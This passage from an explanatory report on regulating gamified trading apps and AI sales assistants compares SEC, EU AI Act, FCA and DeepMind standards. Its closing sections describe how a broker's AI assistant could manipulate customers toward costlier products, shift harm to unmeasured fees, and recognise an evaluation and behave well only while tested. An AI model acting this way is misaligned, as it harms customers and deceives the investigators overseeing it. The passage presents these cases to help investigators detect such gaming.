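The United States has no federal law specifically on gamified trading. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule on the software that brokers and advisers use to predict and guide investors' behavior. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the rule aimed to stop firms from using such technology to benefit themselves at investors' expense, which is close to the definition of exploitation used here. Mambrini reports in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that critics found the proposal too broad and too vague about which technologies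 it covered. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025 and said in its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), that any future action would require a new proposal.

Mambrini describes what remains as a mixture of state enforcement, such as the Robinhood settlement, general rules against fraud, and brokers' and advisers' duties to their clients. Under the main federal fraud rule, showing that customers misunderstood a fee is not enough. The SEC would have to prove that the broker made a misleading statement and either meant to deceive or was reckless. A randomized experiment can't show this, though the broker's experiment logs might.

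### Why the same evidence can pass one standard and fail another

AI developers also have thresholds. In Google DeepMind's safety framework, a critical capability level is a point at which a model's abilities could create severe risks without further precautions. King describes an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in ways that could lead to severe harm.

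This threshold concerns what a model could do if misused, but a verdict on the broker concerns what one product did to its customers. A much weaker model could exploit a broker's customers for years without coming near the threshold, while a very persuasive one could reach it even if every company that used it gave honest advice. A developer's statement that its model is below the threshold is therefore weak evidence of how a broker's assistant built with that model treats customers.

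| Standard | What an investigator would have to show | The invented results |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, manipulation | A manipulative technique, a distorted decision and significant harm | Harm is doubtful for most customers |
| EU AI Act, vulnerable people | Use of a specific vulnerability, distorted behavior and significant harm | Stronger, for customers in debt |
| EU consumer directive | A practice likely to change an average consumer's decision unfairly | Probably enough |
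| FCA rules | Failure to check for exploited biases, or poor value for customers | Probably enough to require changes |
| US federal fraud rule | A misleading statement, made with intent or recklessness | Not enough without internal records |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | A model capable of manipulation that could lead to severe harm | Not relevant evidence |

The standards in the table differ mostly in how much harm they require and whether intent matters. A regulator that wants to use one experiment under several laws should record each customer's losses, not just averages, and request the internal records at the start.

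### The case against regulating design

In the United States, a rule about app design may also be a restriction on speech. *On "Confetti Regulation"* (2022), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, accepts that apps like Robinhood encourage frequent trading that is often bad for customers. But it warns regulators not to ban features such as confetti, casino imagery or push notifications. Such bans could provoke First Amendment lawsuits and damage securities law more broadly, since much of it also controls what companies say.

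This is a good reason to regulate carefully, but it does not protect every feature. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *Central Hudson*, misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection, so a ban on invented deadlines would be easy to defend. For other commercial speech, the government has to show that a restriction directly serves a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary. A ban on confetti would be hard to defend, because there is little evidence that it harms anyone. Requiring the fact box would be easier to defend, because American courts are usually more tolerant of rules that require plain factual statements, and the experiment showed that the box worked.

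Regulators can also change how the broker earns money instead of changing the screen. Mambrini notes that the EU planned to ban payment for order flow from 2026. In the example, a ban on larger payments for selling fund A would remove the broker's reason for the sales instruction.

A second objection is that engaging apps bring in people who would otherwise never invest. Mambrini accepts that gamification can do this by making investing less intimidating. According to the FCA's review, about 1.6 million British adults were using a trading app in 2024, and 47 percent of them were aged 18 to 34. But the feature that helps someone make a first investment may not be the one that later prompts them to trade often. Yelagin found no increase in the number of retail traders after brokers gamified their apps. A broker that believes a feature attracts newcomers can test this by withholding it from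 a random half of new account holders and comparing how many in each half make a suitable first investment.

The argument that some customers would otherwise gamble depends on how many of them there are. Suppose a feature costs 95 customers £30 a year each and keeps another five from losing £400 a year each on gambling sites. The first group loses £2,850 and the second saves £2,000, so customers as a whole are worse off. They would be better off if eight in every hundred were gamblers. Without data on gambling, a broker could use this argument to defend almost any feature. To get the data, it can ask customers in both arms about their gambling, or ask permission to see it in their bank records.

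Other critics think regulators ask too little of companies. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that the proposed EU law still leaves too much of the work to users. The fact box results give this worry some support. The box helped a lot, but 32 percent of customers still did not know which fund charged more, and four of the 12 points of steering remained. Deleting the sales instruction removed all 12 points without requiring anything of customers.

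### How a broker could game the test

A broker that knows what investigators will measure may move the harm somewhere else. If they measure only fund fees, the assistant could stop promoting fund A and start promoting foreign shares. Apps that advertise free trading generally charge a currency fee on those shares. A system that loses reward for selling fund A but still gains it for revenue may make this switch without any employee planning it.

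Total revenue is a useful check. If the assistant no longer raises the measured costs but the broker still earns an extra £8.40 per customer, investigators should find out where the money comes from. It may come from a service that customers value. The broker could also train the assistant to mention the fee just before the quiz on fees, so investigators should keep some questions secret and change them from year to year.

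A broker could also pass by testing mainly people whom the assistant does not harm. Suppose the assistant costs 1 percent of customers £400 a year each and affects nobody else. The average loss across all customers is £4, which a test designed to detect £7 would probably miss. The broker could go further and exclude beginners or people in debt from the sample, perhaps on the grounds that they need protection. Under the Commission's guidelines, authorities usually judge a system by its effect on an average person in the group it targets, but they can look at specific individuals when the manipulation is personalized. Investigators should choose the subgroups themselves, using complaints and the results of simulated conversations.

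An assistant may also behave well only during the test, as in the guidelines' example of a system that learns to recognize an evaluation and stops its bad behavior until it ends. Running the test on ordinary customers in the live app gives the system fewer clues that it is being tested than a special set of test questions. The broker could still change the assistant after the test, so a verdict applies only to a dated version. A small permanent holdout group can show whether later versions do worse.

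The broker may hand over only some of its logs. Suppose investigators ask for 10,000 fund recommendations and receive 8,000, of which 720 leave out the fee, so the rate appears to be 9 percent. If every missing recommendation gave the fee, the true rate would be 7.2 percent, and if none of them did, it would be 27.2 percent. Investigators should publish that range, which gives an honest broker a reason to supply the rest. They would do better still to draw the sample themselves from a complete index of conversations, so that the broker can't choose what to withhold.

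They may not have the power to insist on this. An independent summary of the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the EU's AI Office can now demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, run its own evaluations and impose fines. These powers would help an investigator find out how a developer trained the underlying model. But the summary describes them as powers over the providers of these models, and in the example the broker wrote the prompt that contains the sales instruction.
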